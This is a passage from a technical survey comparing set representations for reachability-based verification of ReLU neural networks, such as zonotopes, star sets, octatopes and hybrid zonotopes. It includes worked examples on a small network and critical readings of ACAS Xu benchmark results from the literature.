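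| Operation | Halfspace polytope | Zonotope | Star set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine map to k dimensions | exponential in general, polynomial if the map is invertible | kn(m + 1) multiplications | kn(m + 1) multiplications |
| Intersection with a halfspace | add one inequality | result is usually not a zonotope | n(m + 1) multiplications, add one inequality |
| Range of a coordinate | two linear programs in n variables | add up m absolute values | two linear programs in m variables |
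| Emptiness | one linear program in n variables | never empty | one linear program in m variables |
| Membership of a point | pn multiplications | one linear program in m variables | one linear program in m variables |

The entry for affine maps of halfspace polytopes follows *Set-based Optimal, Robust, and Resilient Control with Applications to Autonomous Precision Landing* (2025). *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) gives the general rule for the range of a coordinate. The largest value of any linear function has a closed formula on a zonotope but requires a linear program on a polytope. For z1 on the diamond, the formula gives a maximum of |1| + |1| = 2, so the range is [−2, 2].

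Computing the reachable set of a ReLU layer takes one affine map per set, a range for each neuron and an intersection with a halfspace for each split. Star sets make the maps and intersections easy to compute. Finding the ranges requires linear programs with both star sets and halfspace polytopes, but the programs are often larger for halfspace polytopes. In an ACAS Xu network, a linear program over a star set has five variables, while one over a halfspace polytope in a hidden layer has 50. Halfspace polytopes are better only for testing membership, which the algorithms for ReLU layers never do. Zonotopes make it easier to compute ranges and check emptiness, but the intersection of a zonotope with a halfspace is generally not a zonotope.

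The storage each form needs depends on the set. The diamond takes 12 numbers in halfspace form, six as a zonotope and 18 as a star set. In higher dimensions the order can change a lot. A zonotope with ten generators in general position in five dimensions has 420 facets, so it takes 2,520 numbers in halfspace form but 55 as a zonotope.

### Getting the facets back

Affine maps are hard to compute on polytopes in halfspace form because they can require eliminating variables. Star sets postpone this elimination, but finding the facets of a star set still requires it.

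The approximate star set of the small network shows how this goes. Its predicate has ten inequalities in α1, α2, β1 and β2, and the pair (r1, r2) equals (β1, β2). To find the facets in the plane, we eliminate α1 and α2:

- α2 has three upper bounds and three lower bounds, which makes nine comparisons. Four inequalities don't contain α2, so there are now 13. One of them is −1 ≤ 1, and dropping it leaves 12.
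- α1 now has four upper bounds and four lower bounds, which makes 16 comparisons. With the four inequalities that don't contain α1, the total is 20.

Only five of the 20 inequalities define sides of the pentagon: r1 ≥ 0, r2 ≥ 0, r1 ≤ 2, r2 ≤ 2 and r1 + r2 ≤ 3. The others are redundant or repeat these five.

Tiwary's proof that this problem is NP-hard uses the containment problem from the section on star set operations. The intersection of a polytope P in halfspace form and a polytope Q given by its corners is easy to write as a star set, with one coefficient for the weight of each corner of Q. This star set has the same facets as P exactly when P lies inside Q. A fast way to list its facets would therefore decide whether P lies inside Q, a co-NP-complete problem.

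Listing the corners of a projected halfspace polytope is also NP-hard. Listing its facets and corners together may be easier, because Tiwary measures running time against the combined length of the input and output, so a longer output allows more time. He shows that listing both is equivalent to finding all corners of a polytope in halfspace form, a problem that nobody has proved NP-hard or solved in polynomial time.

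A verifier can usually avoid all this, because it can check a safety property with linear programs over α and draw a set without computing its facets. Althoff and colleagues describe the standard drawing method, which chooses some directions, finds how far the set extends in each, and intersects the resulting halfspaces. The result always contains the set. The five directions (−1, 0), (0, −1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give the pentagon exactly, but in general a program doesn't know the right directions in advance.

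### Zonotopes and intervals on the small network

A zonotope can't represent a triangle exactly, so the zonotope method encloses the graph of an unstable ReLU in a parallelogram. The usual choice comes from DeepZ, a verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced in 2018 in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. They consider parallelograms with two vertical sides, at l and u, and two sides of slope λ. If λ is at most u/(u − l), the smallest one enclosing the graph has area (1 − λ)u(u − l), which shrinks as λ grows. For larger λ, the area is −λl(u − l), which grows with λ. The area is therefore smallest at λ = u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper side.

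The area there is −lu, twice the area of the triangle. In terms of the neuron's value x, the output becomes

λx + μ + με, with μ = −ul/(2(u − l)),

where ε is a new coefficient in [−1, 1].

Both neurons of the small network range over [−2, 2], so λ and μ are both ½. With x1 and x2 as the coefficients of the input box, this gives

r1 = ½(x1 + x2) + ½ + ½ε1 and r2 = ½(x1 − x2) + ½ + ½ε2.

Adding them gives y = x1 + 1 + ½ε1 + ½ε2, which ranges over [−1, 3]. If both neurons use the same slope λ, no other slope gives a lower upper bound, since the bound is 4 − 2λ for λ < ½ and 6λ for λ > ½.

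The upper bound of 3 is the same as for the approximate star set, because the parallelogram and the triangle share their upper side. The lower bound is worse because the parallelogram extends below 0, although a ReLU's output is never negative. In the plane of (r1, r2), the zonotope is an octagon with area 7. The star set's pentagon is exactly the part of the octagon where r1 and r2 are both nonnegative, which is half of its area.

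Intervals are not closed under linear maps, so they lose precision even before the ReLU. They enclose the diamond, which has area 8, in the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], which has area 16. This leads to the range [0, 4] for y given in the first section.

The table also includes the deeper example from the triangle relaxation section, where r3 = ReLU(2.5 − r1 − r2) and the true sum r1 + r2 + r3 is always 2.5.

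| Method | Range of y | Area of the set of (r1, r2) | Range of r1 + r2 + r3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact star sets | [0, 2] | 2 | exactly 2.5 |
| Approximate star set | [0, 3] | 3.5 | [2.5, 3] |
| Zonotope | [−1, 3] | 7 | [2.0625, 3] |
| Intervals | [0, 4] | 4 | [0, 6.5] |

Only the exact method proves y ≤ 2.5. If the limit were 3.5, the approximate star set and the zonotope would also prove it, but intervals would not. The zonotope has a larger area than the interval box but gives a tighter bound on y, because it records that r1 and r2 depend on the same inputs.

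The parallelogram and the triangle differ by two inequalities. For a neuron with the range [−2, 2], the parallelogram has corners (−2, −1), (−2, 0), (2, 2) and (2, 1). Requiring the output to be at least 0 and at least x cuts it down to the triangle. The verifier PyRAT takes a similar approach, adding two inequalities on the zonotope's coefficients for each unstable neuron. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) calls the result a constrained zonotope, which also fits the definition of a star set. The paper reports that the solvers PyRAT needs for this struggle with larger networks and more constraints.

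Zonotopes without such inequalities need no solver. DeepZ's work per unstable neuron grows linearly with the number of generators, and it rounds every coefficient outward so that floating-point errors can't make it prove a false property. On a digit classifier with 88,500 hidden neurons, DeepZ proved 97% of the robustness properties tested for a disturbance of 0.1 per pixel, in 133 seconds on average, but the network had been trained with DiffAI to withstand such disturbances.

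### The 2019 comparison on ACAS Xu

Tran and colleagues compared these representations when they first applied star sets to ReLU networks. They tested 17 network-property pairs, and the property holds in all of them. The exact methods were Reluplex, star sets, and the polyhedron method, which stores sets in halfspace form. The other three methods over-approximate. The table gives times in seconds.

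| Property, network | Reluplex | Polyhedron | Exact star | Zonotope | DeepPoly | Approximate star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1, N1_1 | 5,986 | timeout | 1,481.2 | proved, 0.07 | proved, 6.22 | proved, 13.79 |
| φ2, N1_3 | 1,102 | timeout | 77.3 | unknown, 0.06 | unknown, 6.3 | unknown, 6.01 |
| φ2, N2_1 | 1,173 | timeout | 51.57 | unknown, 0.062 | unknown, 5.72 | proved, 5.91 |
| φ2, N2_2 | 634 | timeout | 35.8 | unknown, 0.084 | unknown, 5.83 | proved, 5.8 |
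| φ2, N2_3 | 1,014 | timeout | 36.1 | unknown, 0.073 | unknown, 5.89 | unknown, 5.79 |
| φ2, N5_1 | 1,097 | timeout | 17.76 | unknown, 0.081 | unknown, 5.85 | unknown, 5.76 |
| φ3, N1_5 | 393 | 1,520.29 | 33.39 | unknown, 0.0796 | unknown, 6.1 | proved, 5.89 |
| φ3, N2_2 | 451 | timeout | 43.66 | unknown, 0.056 | unknown, 5.57 | proved, 5.66 |
| φ3, N2_3 | 293 | 2,759 | 37.23 | unknown, 0.08 | unknown, 6.04 | proved, 5.66 |
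| φ3, N2_8 | 653 | 1,152.6 | 31.04 | proved, 0.102 | proved, 6.36 | proved, 7.47 |
| φ3, N2_9 | 61 | 233 | 6.33 | proved, 0.065 | proved, 5.76 | proved, 5.88 |
| φ3, N3_7 | 357 | 1,115.6 | 14 | unknown, 0.085 | proved, 5.88 | proved, 6 |
| φ3, N3_8 | 149 | 770 | 15.2 | unknown, 0.08 | unknown, 5.53 | proved, 5.83 |
| φ3, N3_9 | 715 | 1,664.4 | 40.9 | unknown, 0.076 | unknown, 6.25 | proved, 6.13 |
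| φ3, N4_9 | 489 | 1,098.7 | 22.2 | proved, 0.049 | proved, 5.3 | proved, 5.57 |
| φ3, N5_1 | 585 | 1,005.3 | 18.43 | unknown, 0.069 | unknown, 5.8 | proved, 5.83 |
| φ3, N5_7 | 42 | 275.1 | 7.69 | proved, 0.054 | proved, 5.5 | proved, 5.54 |

The zonotope method proved 5 cases, DeepPoly proved 6, and the approximate star method proved 14. Tran and colleagues report that the exact star method was on average 19 times as fast as Reluplex and more than 70 times as fast as the polyhedron method.

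The exact star method ran on 90 cores, while Reluplex uses only one for a single case. Tran and colleagues timed only one case, φ3 on N2_8, with different numbers of cores. In that case, the star method was 25 times as fast on 90 cores as on one, and on one core it was slower than Reluplex. If the other cases gained as much from the extra cores, the average ratio of 19 would fall to about 0.7 on one core, and Reluplex would be faster in most cases. This estimate is rough because it relies on a single case.

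The average also gives short cases as much weight as long ones. In total, Reluplex took 15,194 seconds and the exact star method took 1,970, about an eighth as long. A user with 90 cores could run all 17 Reluplex cases in parallel, which would take as long as the slowest case, 5,986 seconds. That is about three times as long as the star method takes to run all 17 one after another.

The comparison with the polyhedron method is fairer, because both methods ran on 90 cores. It is the best evidence in this test that star sets beat halfspace form, though it compares two programs and not just two representations. The average speedup of 70 times, which excludes φ1, is conservative in one respect, because the polyhedron method hit its one-hour limit in six of the 16 cases averaged. In the ten cases that the polyhedron method finished, the star method was about 50 times as fast.

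The over-approximate methods ran on one core, so the core counts don't distort their ratios to Reluplex. Tran and colleagues give an average ratio of 118 for the approximate star set, but this includes the three cases in which it returned "unknown", and an early "unknown" isn't a faster proof. The average over the 14 cases it proved is about 100. The problem is much worse for the zonotope method, whose average of 12,734 includes 12 failures.

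DeepPoly and the approximate star set took nearly the same time in most cases, probably because Tran and colleagues used their own implementation, which solved linear programs to find the ranges for both methods. The published version of DeepPoly does not need a solver.

The results suggest using the methods in sequence, with the zonotope first, then the approximate star set on the cases still unproved, and the exact method last. A verifier would then need the exact method only for φ2 on N1_3, N2_3 and N5_1. Based on the times in the table, all 17 proofs would take about 200 seconds instead of 1,970.

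### Hexatopes and octatopes

Computing the range of a zonotope is fast because its predicate is a box, while a general star set needs a linear program. Bak, Dohmen and colleagues (2024), in *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification*, looked for predicates between these two cases. A hexatope is a star set whose predicate contains only difference constraints, αᵢ − αⱼ ≤ b. An octatope also allows sums, with inequalities of the form ±αᵢ ± αⱼ ≤ b. Both can express bounds on a single variable by comparing it with an extra variable fixed at 0. In two variables, a hexatope's predicate has at most six sides and an octatope's at most eight.

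Maximizing a linear function under difference constraints amounts to a minimum-cost flow problem, the task of shipping goods through a network at the lowest total cost. Each variable becomes a node, and each constraint αᵢ − αⱼ ≤ b becomes a route from node j to node i with cost b per unit. The objective determines how many units each node must receive or send out.

Suppose we want the largest value of 2α1 − α2 over the box −1 ≤ α1, α2 ≤ 1 with the constraint α1 ≤ α2. Node 1 must receive two units, node 2 must send one, and node 0, which stands for the number 0, must send the other. The route from node 2 to node 1 has cost 0 because α1 − α2 ≤ 0, and the route from node 0 to node 1 has cost 1 because α1 ≤ 1. The minimum-cost plan sends one unit along each route, for a total cost of 1. This equals the largest value of 2α1 − α2, which occurs at (1, 1).

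An octatope reduces to the same problem after doubling the number of variables. Each α becomes ½(α⁺ − α⁻), and each sum or difference becomes two difference constraints. Minimum-cost flow has strongly polynomial algorithms, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints and not on the size of the coefficients. Nobody knows such an algorithm for general linear programs. (The paper credits this property to the out-of-kilter algorithm, but the running time it gives for that algorithm grows with the largest demand at a node. Other algorithms that it cites do have the property.)

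Bak and colleagues place both classes between zonotopes and star sets in what they can describe. That is true only if the number of variables is fixed. The predicate 0 ≤ t1 ≤ t2 ≤ … ≤ tₖ ≤ 1 contains only difference constraints and defines a simplex with k + 1 corners, and every polytope with k + 1 corners is an affine image of such a simplex. For instance, the right half of the diamond consists of the points

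(2, 0) + t2(−2, 2) + t1(0, −4) with 0 ≤ t1 ≤ t2 ≤ 1.

So every polytope is a hexatope, but it may need one variable fewer than it has corners, and that number can be astronomical.

In practice a verifier keeps its existing variables, so a split can add a constraint that doesn't fit the set's form. The four star sets of the small network are octatopes because their splits added only constraints such as α1 + α2 ≥ 0. Splitting on a neuron with the value 2α1 + α2 + 1 would add 2α1 + α2 ≥ −1, which an octatope can't store. The part of the box that satisfies this constraint has area 3. The tightest octagon around that part uses α1 + α2 ≥ −1 instead and has area 3.5, while a hexatope or a zonotope would have to keep the whole box, with area 4.

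For this reason, Bak and colleagues keep star sets and use octatopes only as a filter, like the outer zonotope in the section on neuron ranges. After each split, the algorithm tightens the octatope by solving more linear programs over the star set.

The table gives the number of linear programs in seven ACAS Xu cases. Where there are two numbers, the first is for programs that find neuron ranges and the second is for those that tighten the filter. The last column gives the number of range programs that would remain even with a perfect filter, because their neurons are unstable.

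| Property, network | No filter | Zonotope, never tightened | Zonotope, tightened | Hexatope | Octatope | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ3, N1_6 | 91,762 | 11,152 | 3,382 + 12,765 | 2,635 + 38,400 | 2,571 + 115,200 | 1,886 |
| φ3, N2_7 | 77,896 | 9,365 | 2,921 + 12,280 | 2,240 + 36,840 | 2,198 + 110,520 | 1,626 |
| φ3, N3_5 | 80,988 | 8,990 | 2,711 + 10,407 | 2,131 + 31,230 | 2,092 + 93,690 | 1,710 |
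| φ3, N5_2 | 54,758 | 15,523 | 7,762 + 21,249 | 6,820 + 63,750 | 6,704 + 191,250 | 3,779 |
| φ4, N1_4 | 53,036 | 7,736 | 2,597 + 11,828 | 2,389 + 35,493 | 2,330 + 106,476 | 1,926 |
| φ4, N2_7 | 38,748 | 3,851 | 1,249 + 5,533 | 888 + 16,620 | 861 + 49,860 | 753 |
| φ4, N5_9 | 68,750 | 8,814 | 2,952 + 9,906 | 2,286 + 29,730 | 2,151 + 89,190 | 1,591 |

The new forms work as filters. In the first case, the tightened zonotope leaves 1,496 unnecessary range programs and the octatope leaves 685. But tightening the octatope takes so many linear programs that the total is higher than with no filter in all seven cases. The untightened zonotope has the lowest total in every case.

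Part of this may be avoidable. The counts are consistent with about ten linear programs per tightening for the zonotope, 30 for the hexatope and 90 for the octatope. Five variables allow only 50 different octagon constraints, so the code apparently handled each pair of variables twice. Even with 50, the octatope would need about five times as many linear programs as the zonotope. The tightening method that did best in the 2020 tests on zonotopes used no linear programs, and octatopes would probably need something similar.

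The faster algorithm didn't save time in practice either. For φ4 on N2_7, the program optimized over the octagon constraints 38,748 times. Gurobi solved each problem as an ordinary linear program in 0.17 milliseconds on average. A minimum-cost flow routine from the Python library networkx took about 1.9 milliseconds, 11 times as long, and failed on 0.65% of the calls because of numerical problems. Bak and colleagues don't claim an overall speed-up. They argue that improving flow solvers and tightening methods is probably easier than finding new ways to speed up linear programming.

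## Constrained and hybrid zonotopes

Hexatopes and octatopes limit which inequalities a star set can use. Constrained zonotopes replace the inequalities with equations and can still represent every polytope. Scott, Raimondo and colleagues introduced them in 2016 for estimating the state of a machine and detecting faults in it. A constrained zonotope is the set of points

c + Gξ with Aξ = b and every coefficient ξⱼ in [−1, 1].

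The columns of G are the generators, and each row of A gives one equation on the coefficients. Without equations, the set is an ordinary zonotope.

Constrained zonotopes describe the same sets as bounded star sets. Every constrained zonotope is a star set, because each equality constraint can be written as two inequalities and the range [−1, 1] adds two more for each coefficient.

To go the other way, suppose the predicate keeps each αⱼ between pⱼ and qⱼ. We can write αⱼ as (pⱼ + qⱼ)/2 + ½(qⱼ − pⱼ)ξⱼ, with ξⱼ in [−1, 1]. Every other inequality w·α ≤ d then becomes an equation. If l is the smallest value of w·α on the box, the inequality means that w·α lies between l and d, so

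w·α = (l + d)/2 + ½(d − l)ξ′

for some new coefficient ξ′ in [−1, 1]. This slack coefficient records how much room the inequality leaves. Its generator is zero because it only appears in the equation. (If l is greater than d, the star set is empty.)

In the small network, take star set A, where both neurons are on. Its coefficients are already in [−1, 1], so ξ1 = α1 and ξ2 = α2. The value z1 = ξ1 + ξ2 never exceeds 2, so the condition z1 ≥ 0 means that z1 = 1 + ξ3 for some ξ3 in [−1, 1]. The same holds for z2 with a coefficient ξ4. The two equations are

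ξ1 + ξ2 − ξ3 = 1 and ξ1 − ξ2 − ξ4 = 1.

The center is (0, 0) and the generators are (1, 1), (1, −1), (0, 0) and (0, 0). The coefficients (1, 1, 1, −1) satisfy both equations and give the corner (2, 0) of the triangle. The diamond's corner (−2, 0) would need ξ3 = −3, so it isn't in the set.

### What differs in practice

A star set that starts with m coefficients in a box and gains p inequalities from splits becomes a constrained zonotope with m + p generators and p equations. Star set A takes 24 numbers in star form and 20 in this form, because the box no longer needs storing. In the last hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network, a star set takes at most 2,160 numbers, but the same set as a constrained zonotope can have 305 generators and 300 equations, which take 107,100 numbers. At most 2,400 of these are nonzero, so a program that stores only nonzero entries avoids most of this increase. Finding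 a neuron's range takes similar work in both forms, since many LP solvers add slack variables to inequalities anyway.

Equations are convenient for intersections. A point in two constrained zonotopes must satisfy c + Gξ = c′ + G′ξ′, which adds n equations, while a star set needs 2n inequalities to express the same condition. Inequalities are more convenient for ReLUs, because ReLU splits and triangle relaxations both consist of them, so PyRAT's constrained zonotopes use inequalities.

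*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* also describes a way to bound a neuron without an LP solver. Suppose we want a lower bound on a linear function f of the coefficients, and every point of the set satisfies g ≥ 0 for another linear function g. For any λ ≥ 0, f − λg is at most f on the set, so the minimum of f − λg over the box [−1, 1]ᵐ is a lower bound on f. This minimum can be computed from a sum of absolute values, as for a zonotope. PyRAT uses one λ for each constraint and improves them by gradient ascent.

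For example, on star set B the neuron z4 = r1 + 0.5 equals α1 + α2 + 0.5, and the split at z1 added the constraint α1 + α2 ≥ 0. For a given λ, the lower bound on z4 is the minimum of 0.5 + (1 − λ)(α1 + α2) over the box, which is 0.5 − 2|1 − λ|.

| λ | Lower bound on z4 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 |

At λ = 0 the bound is the quick estimate from the input box, and at λ = 1 it is the exact minimum. Any λ between 0.75 and 1.25 is enough to prove that z4 is never negative. If the search for λ stops early, the bound is looser but still correct. PyRAT can also round every operation in the safe direction.

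### Binary coefficients

A constrained zonotope is convex, so an exact ReLU program would need a list of them, as it does with star sets. Hybrid zonotopes, which Bird, Pangborn and colleagues introduced in 2021, put the whole list into one description. They add binary coefficients t, each of which is either −1 or 1:

c + Gξ + Ht with Aξ + Bt = b.

If we choose a value for every binary coefficient, the terms Ht and Bt become constants, leaving a constrained zonotope with center c + Ht and equations Aξ = b − Bt. With k binary coefficients there are 2ᵏ choices, so a hybrid zonotope is a union of at most 2ᵏ constrained zonotopes, some of which may be empty. Conversely, hybrid zonotopes can represent the union of any collection of polytopes, as Koeln, Bird and colleagues (2023) state in *zonoLAB*, a paper on a software toolbox for these sets.

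The L-shape from the first section, which no star set can represent, needs only one binary coefficient. Its points are (p, q) with p = ½(1 + ξ1) and q = ½(1 + ξ2), under the equations

ξ1 + ξ3 = t − 1 and ξ2 + ξ4 = −t − 1.

For t = 1, the second equation requires ξ2 + ξ4 = −2, so ξ2 = −1 and q = 0, while p can be anything from 0 to 1. For t = −1, p = 0 and q is free. The two values of t give the two arms of the L.

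The graph of a ReLU is also two segments that meet at a point. Setting v = a(p − q) and r = ap turns the L into the graph of r = max(0, v) for v between −a and a. One ReLU therefore needs four continuous generators, one binary generator and two equations.

### The hybrid zonotope of a network

*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci et al., 2023) gets the same counts from a different construction. The ReLU graph on [−a, a] consists of two sides of the parallelogram with corners (−a, 0), (0, 0), (a, a) and (0, a). A copy of this parallelogram centered at (a, a/2) meets the original only along the side from (0, 0) to (a, a), and a copy centered at (−a, −a/2) meets it only along the side from (−a, 0) to (0, 0). Intersecting the original with the union of the two copies therefore leaves exactly the ReLU graph. A single binary generator, (a, a/2), gives both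 positions of the copy. The original and the copy have two continuous generators each, for a total of four, and the equations require a point in the original and a point in the copy to have the same two coordinates.

For a = 2, with continuous coefficients η1 to η4, the formulas are

v = η1 + η2 and r = 1 + η1,

with η1 + η2 = η3 + η4 + 2t and 1 + η1 = η3 + t.

If t = 1, the equations force η2 to be 1, so r and v are both 1 + η1 and the neuron is on. If t = −1, they force η1 to be −1, so r = 0 and the neuron is off.

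A network needs one such graph for every neuron, plus one equation per neuron that sets its value v to the weighted sum from the previous layer. Ortiz and colleagues conclude that a network with N neurons needs 4N continuous generators, N binary generators and 3N equations. The input set's own generators and equations come on top of this. (Their theorem leaves out the generators of the input box, but the counts in their experiments include them.)

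The small network has two neurons, and its input square has two generators with coefficients x1 and x2. Its hybrid zonotope therefore has ten continuous generators, two binary generators and six equations. Write θ1 to θ4 for the coefficients of the second neuron's graph. The output is y = r1 + r2 = 2 + η1 + θ1, and the two binary coefficients give four constrained zonotopes:

| t1, t2 | Equation for z1 | Equation for z2 | Output y | Star set |
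|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | x1 + x2 = 1 + η1 | x1 − x2 = 1 + θ1 | 2 + η1 + θ1 | A |
| 1, −1 | x1 + x2 = 1 + η1 | x1 − x2 = θ2 − 1 | 1 + η1 | B |
| −1, 1 | x1 + x2 = η2 − 1 | x1 − x2 = 1 + θ1 | 1 + θ1 | C |
| −1, −1 | x1 + x2 = η2 − 1 | x1 − x2 = θ2 − 1 | 0 | D |

The exact algorithm produces these four star sets by splitting. The first row contains the two equations of the constrained zonotope for star set A, with η1 and θ1 in place of ξ3 and ξ4.

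Ortiz and colleagues use one number a for the whole network and assume that it is large enough for every neuron. If a is too small, the equations exclude some inputs. With a = 0.5, the small network's hybrid zonotope contains no input for which z1 or z2 exceeds 0.5, so its largest y is 1. A program could then wrongly conclude that y never exceeds 1.5, although the input (1, 0) gives 2.

### Listing the pieces or searching them later

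Building a hybrid zonotope takes little more than arranging the network's weights in a few matrices. Answering a question about it, such as what the largest value of y is, is harder because it requires solving a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables can take only discrete values, here −1 and 1. Checking whether the outputs overlap an unsafe region is also an MILP, and *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (Chung and Kousik, 2025) points out that this check is NP-complete.

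Solvers usually handle an MILP by branch and bound. They first let every binary coefficient range over [−1, 1], which gives a linear program whose optimum is an upper bound. If the bound isn't good enough, they choose a binary coefficient, set it to −1 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in the other, and repeat.

On a ReLU graph, letting t range over [−1, 1] gives exactly the triangle relaxation. For a = 2, the equations then allow all values with η1 ≤ t ≤ η2. Such a t exists whenever η1 ≤ η2, or equivalently r ≤ 1 + ½v, which is the triangle's upper side. The limits η2 ≤ 1 and η1 ≥ −1 give the other two sides, r ≥ v and r ≥ 0.

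On the small network, the MILP solver can follow the same steps as the mixed star method, which splits some neurons and relaxes others. The solver's first bound on y is 3, and it needs three pieces to prove y ≤ 2.5. Unlike the mixed star method, the solver itself selects which neurons to split.

The choice of a affects how long this search takes. With a = 10, each triangle extends over [−10, 10] and the first bound on y is 11 instead of 3. The final answer is the same, but the solver may have to explore more branches to reach it.

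| Task | List of star sets | Hybrid zonotope |
|---|---|---|
| Build the set for N neurons | up to 2ᴺ star sets, with linear programs for the ranges | 4N continuous generators, N binary generators and 3N equations |
| Find the largest value of an output | one linear program per star set | one MILP |
| Find the largest value of another output | one linear program per star set | one more MILP, with a new search |
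| Draw the set | draw each star set | find the nonempty choices, then draw each piece |

In the star method, the number of star sets can grow exponentially. Ortiz and colleagues write that the number of binary variables grows exponentially, but star sets have none. A hybrid zonotope with N binary coefficients also has 2ᴺ possible pieces. Its description grows only linearly, which saves storage, but the time to solve an MILP can still grow exponentially.

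A list of star sets is more useful than a single hybrid zonotope when there are many questions to answer. The exact algorithm found 421 star sets for property φ3 on the ACAS Xu network N2_8, so each new question about one linear function of the outputs requires solving 421 small linear programs. A hybrid zonotope of the whole network would have 1,205 continuous coefficients, 300 binary ones and 900 equations, and each new question would require solving an MILP of that size.

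Drawing the set also requires the list. The zonoLAB toolbox first finds every binary choice that gives a nonempty set and then plots each of these constrained zonotopes. Plotting even one of them can be slow. Koeln and colleagues needed 15,432 linear programs and about a minute to plot a random three-dimensional constrained zonotope with 50 generators and 26 equations. An ordinary zonotope with 200 generators took about a second.

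A hybrid zonotope is more convenient than a list of star sets when the input set changes. Ortiz and colleagues build one for a large box of inputs and then intersect it with any smaller input set of interest, without processing the network again. A list of star sets for the large box can also be restricted to a smaller input set, by adding inequalities on α, but the program has to compute the whole list first.

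Hybrid zonotopes also have an advantage in feedback loops, where the number of star sets can multiply at every step. If a network with N neurons controls a system with n state variables for k steps, representing the final states as a hybrid zonotope adds 4kN continuous generators, kN binary generators and k(n + 3N) equations.

### How many pieces real networks have

Ortiz and colleagues tested their construction on three small networks. The first approximates the function cos(x1) + sin(x2), the second imitates a controller that steers a simple moving object toward a goal, and the third distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s.

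| Network | Neurons | Continuous generators | Equations | Possible binary choices | Nonempty choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 40 | 162 | 120 | about 1.1 trillion | 829 |
| Controller | 12 | 50 | 36 | 4,096 | 32 |
| Digits | 10 | 824 | 30 | 1,024 | not reported |

They also followed the controller for five steps from a small square of starting states. The hybrid zonotope had 60 binary coefficients, and only eight of the 2⁶⁰ combinations of their values were possible.

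In the function and controller networks, so few choices are nonempty that a list of star sets would be short too. Ortiz and colleagues also give no running times. The experiments therefore confirm that the representation works, but not that it is faster than splitting.

For the digit network, the input set was a box around the average image of a digit, extending a fraction of the standard deviation σ in each pixel. The MILPs gave the exact range of the network's output for each fraction. The network got 99.5% of the test images right, but at about 0.3σ the box already contained images that it got wrong. The network has only ten neurons, so these results are little evidence of how the method would perform on the digit classifiers in the earlier tests, which have 140 to 4,000.

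PyRAT implements hybrid zonotopes alongside its other representations. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* describes this as translating the network into an MILP, which shifts the difficulty to the solver. It reports that the approach currently works only for small networks, but gives no network sizes or running times.

### Training a network to avoid an unsafe region

Chung and Kousik use hybrid zonotopes both to check networks and to repair unsafe ones. They multiply the range of the input coefficients by a factor r and use an MILP to find r*, the smallest r for which some output is unsafe. The network is safe on the original input set exactly when r* is greater than 1. To repair an unsafe network, they train it to minimize 1 − r*.

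For the small network, the largest y on the square scaled by r is 2r. If outputs of at least 2.5 are unsafe, r* is 1.25, so the network is safe and the loss is −0.25. If outputs of at least 1.5 are unsafe, r* is 0.75 and the loss is 0.25. Training would then change the weights until no input in the full square gave an unsafe output.

Training needs the gradient of the loss, which the optimum of an MILP may not provide. Chung and Kousik therefore let the binary coefficients range over [−1, 1], add a smoothing term and differentiate the solution of that problem. The relaxed loss is too pessimistic. For example, in the small network with a = 2 and the limit 2.5, the relaxed outputs satisfy y ≤ 2 + x1. Without the smoothing term, the relaxed r* and the loss are then both 0.5, although the network is safe. To avoid training longer than necessary, Chung and Kousik solve the exact MILP every five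 iterations and stop once the solution shows that the network is safe.

They tested this on networks with two inputs and two outputs, trained to approximate a smooth function. The input set was the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], and the outputs initially overlapped an unsafe square.

| Hidden layers | Total time (seconds) | One exact MILP check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| 30 | 0.11 | 0.008 |
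| 120 | 11.0 | 0.10 |
| 240 | 47.9 | 0.32 |
| 120, 120 | 47.4 | 0.42 |
| 80, 80, 80 | 48.7 | 1.40 |

Their earlier method, whose set description grows exponentially with the number of neurons, took 3.7 seconds for 10 neurons and 1,598 seconds for 20, and timed out at 30. In the new method, solving the MILP takes only a small part of the time. For 240 neurons, 97.9% of the training time was spent computing the gradient, which requires inverting large matrices.

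An MILP with 240 binary coefficients that takes a third of a second looks surprising next to PyRAT's experience, but the small number of inputs probably explains much of it. Each neuron in the first hidden layer changes sign along a straight line in the input square, and 240 lines cut a square into at most 28,921 regions. The network with one layer of 240 neurons therefore has at most 28,921 activation patterns whose inputs cover a nonzero area, out of 2²⁴⁰ conceivable patterns. With 20 neurons, there are at most 211. A star set program that recomputes the ranges on each piece would produce no more sets than these bounds, so the failure of the earlier method isn't evidence against listing pieces in general.

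The check also became slower with depth, from 0.32 seconds for one layer to 1.40 seconds for three layers with the same number of neurons. Chung and Kousik ran each size only once.

Chung and Kousik also trained controllers for two simulated systems. The first controller had to keep a simple moving object inside a given non-convex region. With three neurons, training took 625 iterations and 12.6 seconds. The result was very sensitive to the settings, and training failed to find a safe controller when the learning rate was too high. The second system was a drifting car that has to park between obstacles. Training took 13.7 seconds for networks with 44 hidden neurons in total. The reachable set included an allowance for the error of the learned car model, which they estimated from samples.

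### Convex hulls and tighter relaxations

An MILP solver prunes more branches when the relaxed set is small. The smallest possible relaxation is the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the hybrid zonotope. In *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes*, Glunt, Robbins and colleagues (2025) call a hybrid zonotope sharp if relaxing its binary coefficients gives exactly the convex hull. Sharpness depends on the description as well as the set, since two descriptions of the same set can have different relaxations.

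The hybrid zonotope of a single ReLU is sharp because its relaxation is the triangle, which is its convex hull. The hybrid zonotope of the small network isn't sharp, because its relaxation in the plane of (r1, r2) is the pentagon of the approximate star set, with area 3.5, while the convex hull is a triangle with area 2. Glunt and colleagues prove that affine maps and Cartesian products (which place independent sets side by side) preserve sharpness, and they give a formula for unions that also preserves it. Intersections often don't preserve it, and the small network's set loses sharpness when the equations tie both neurons to the same inputs.

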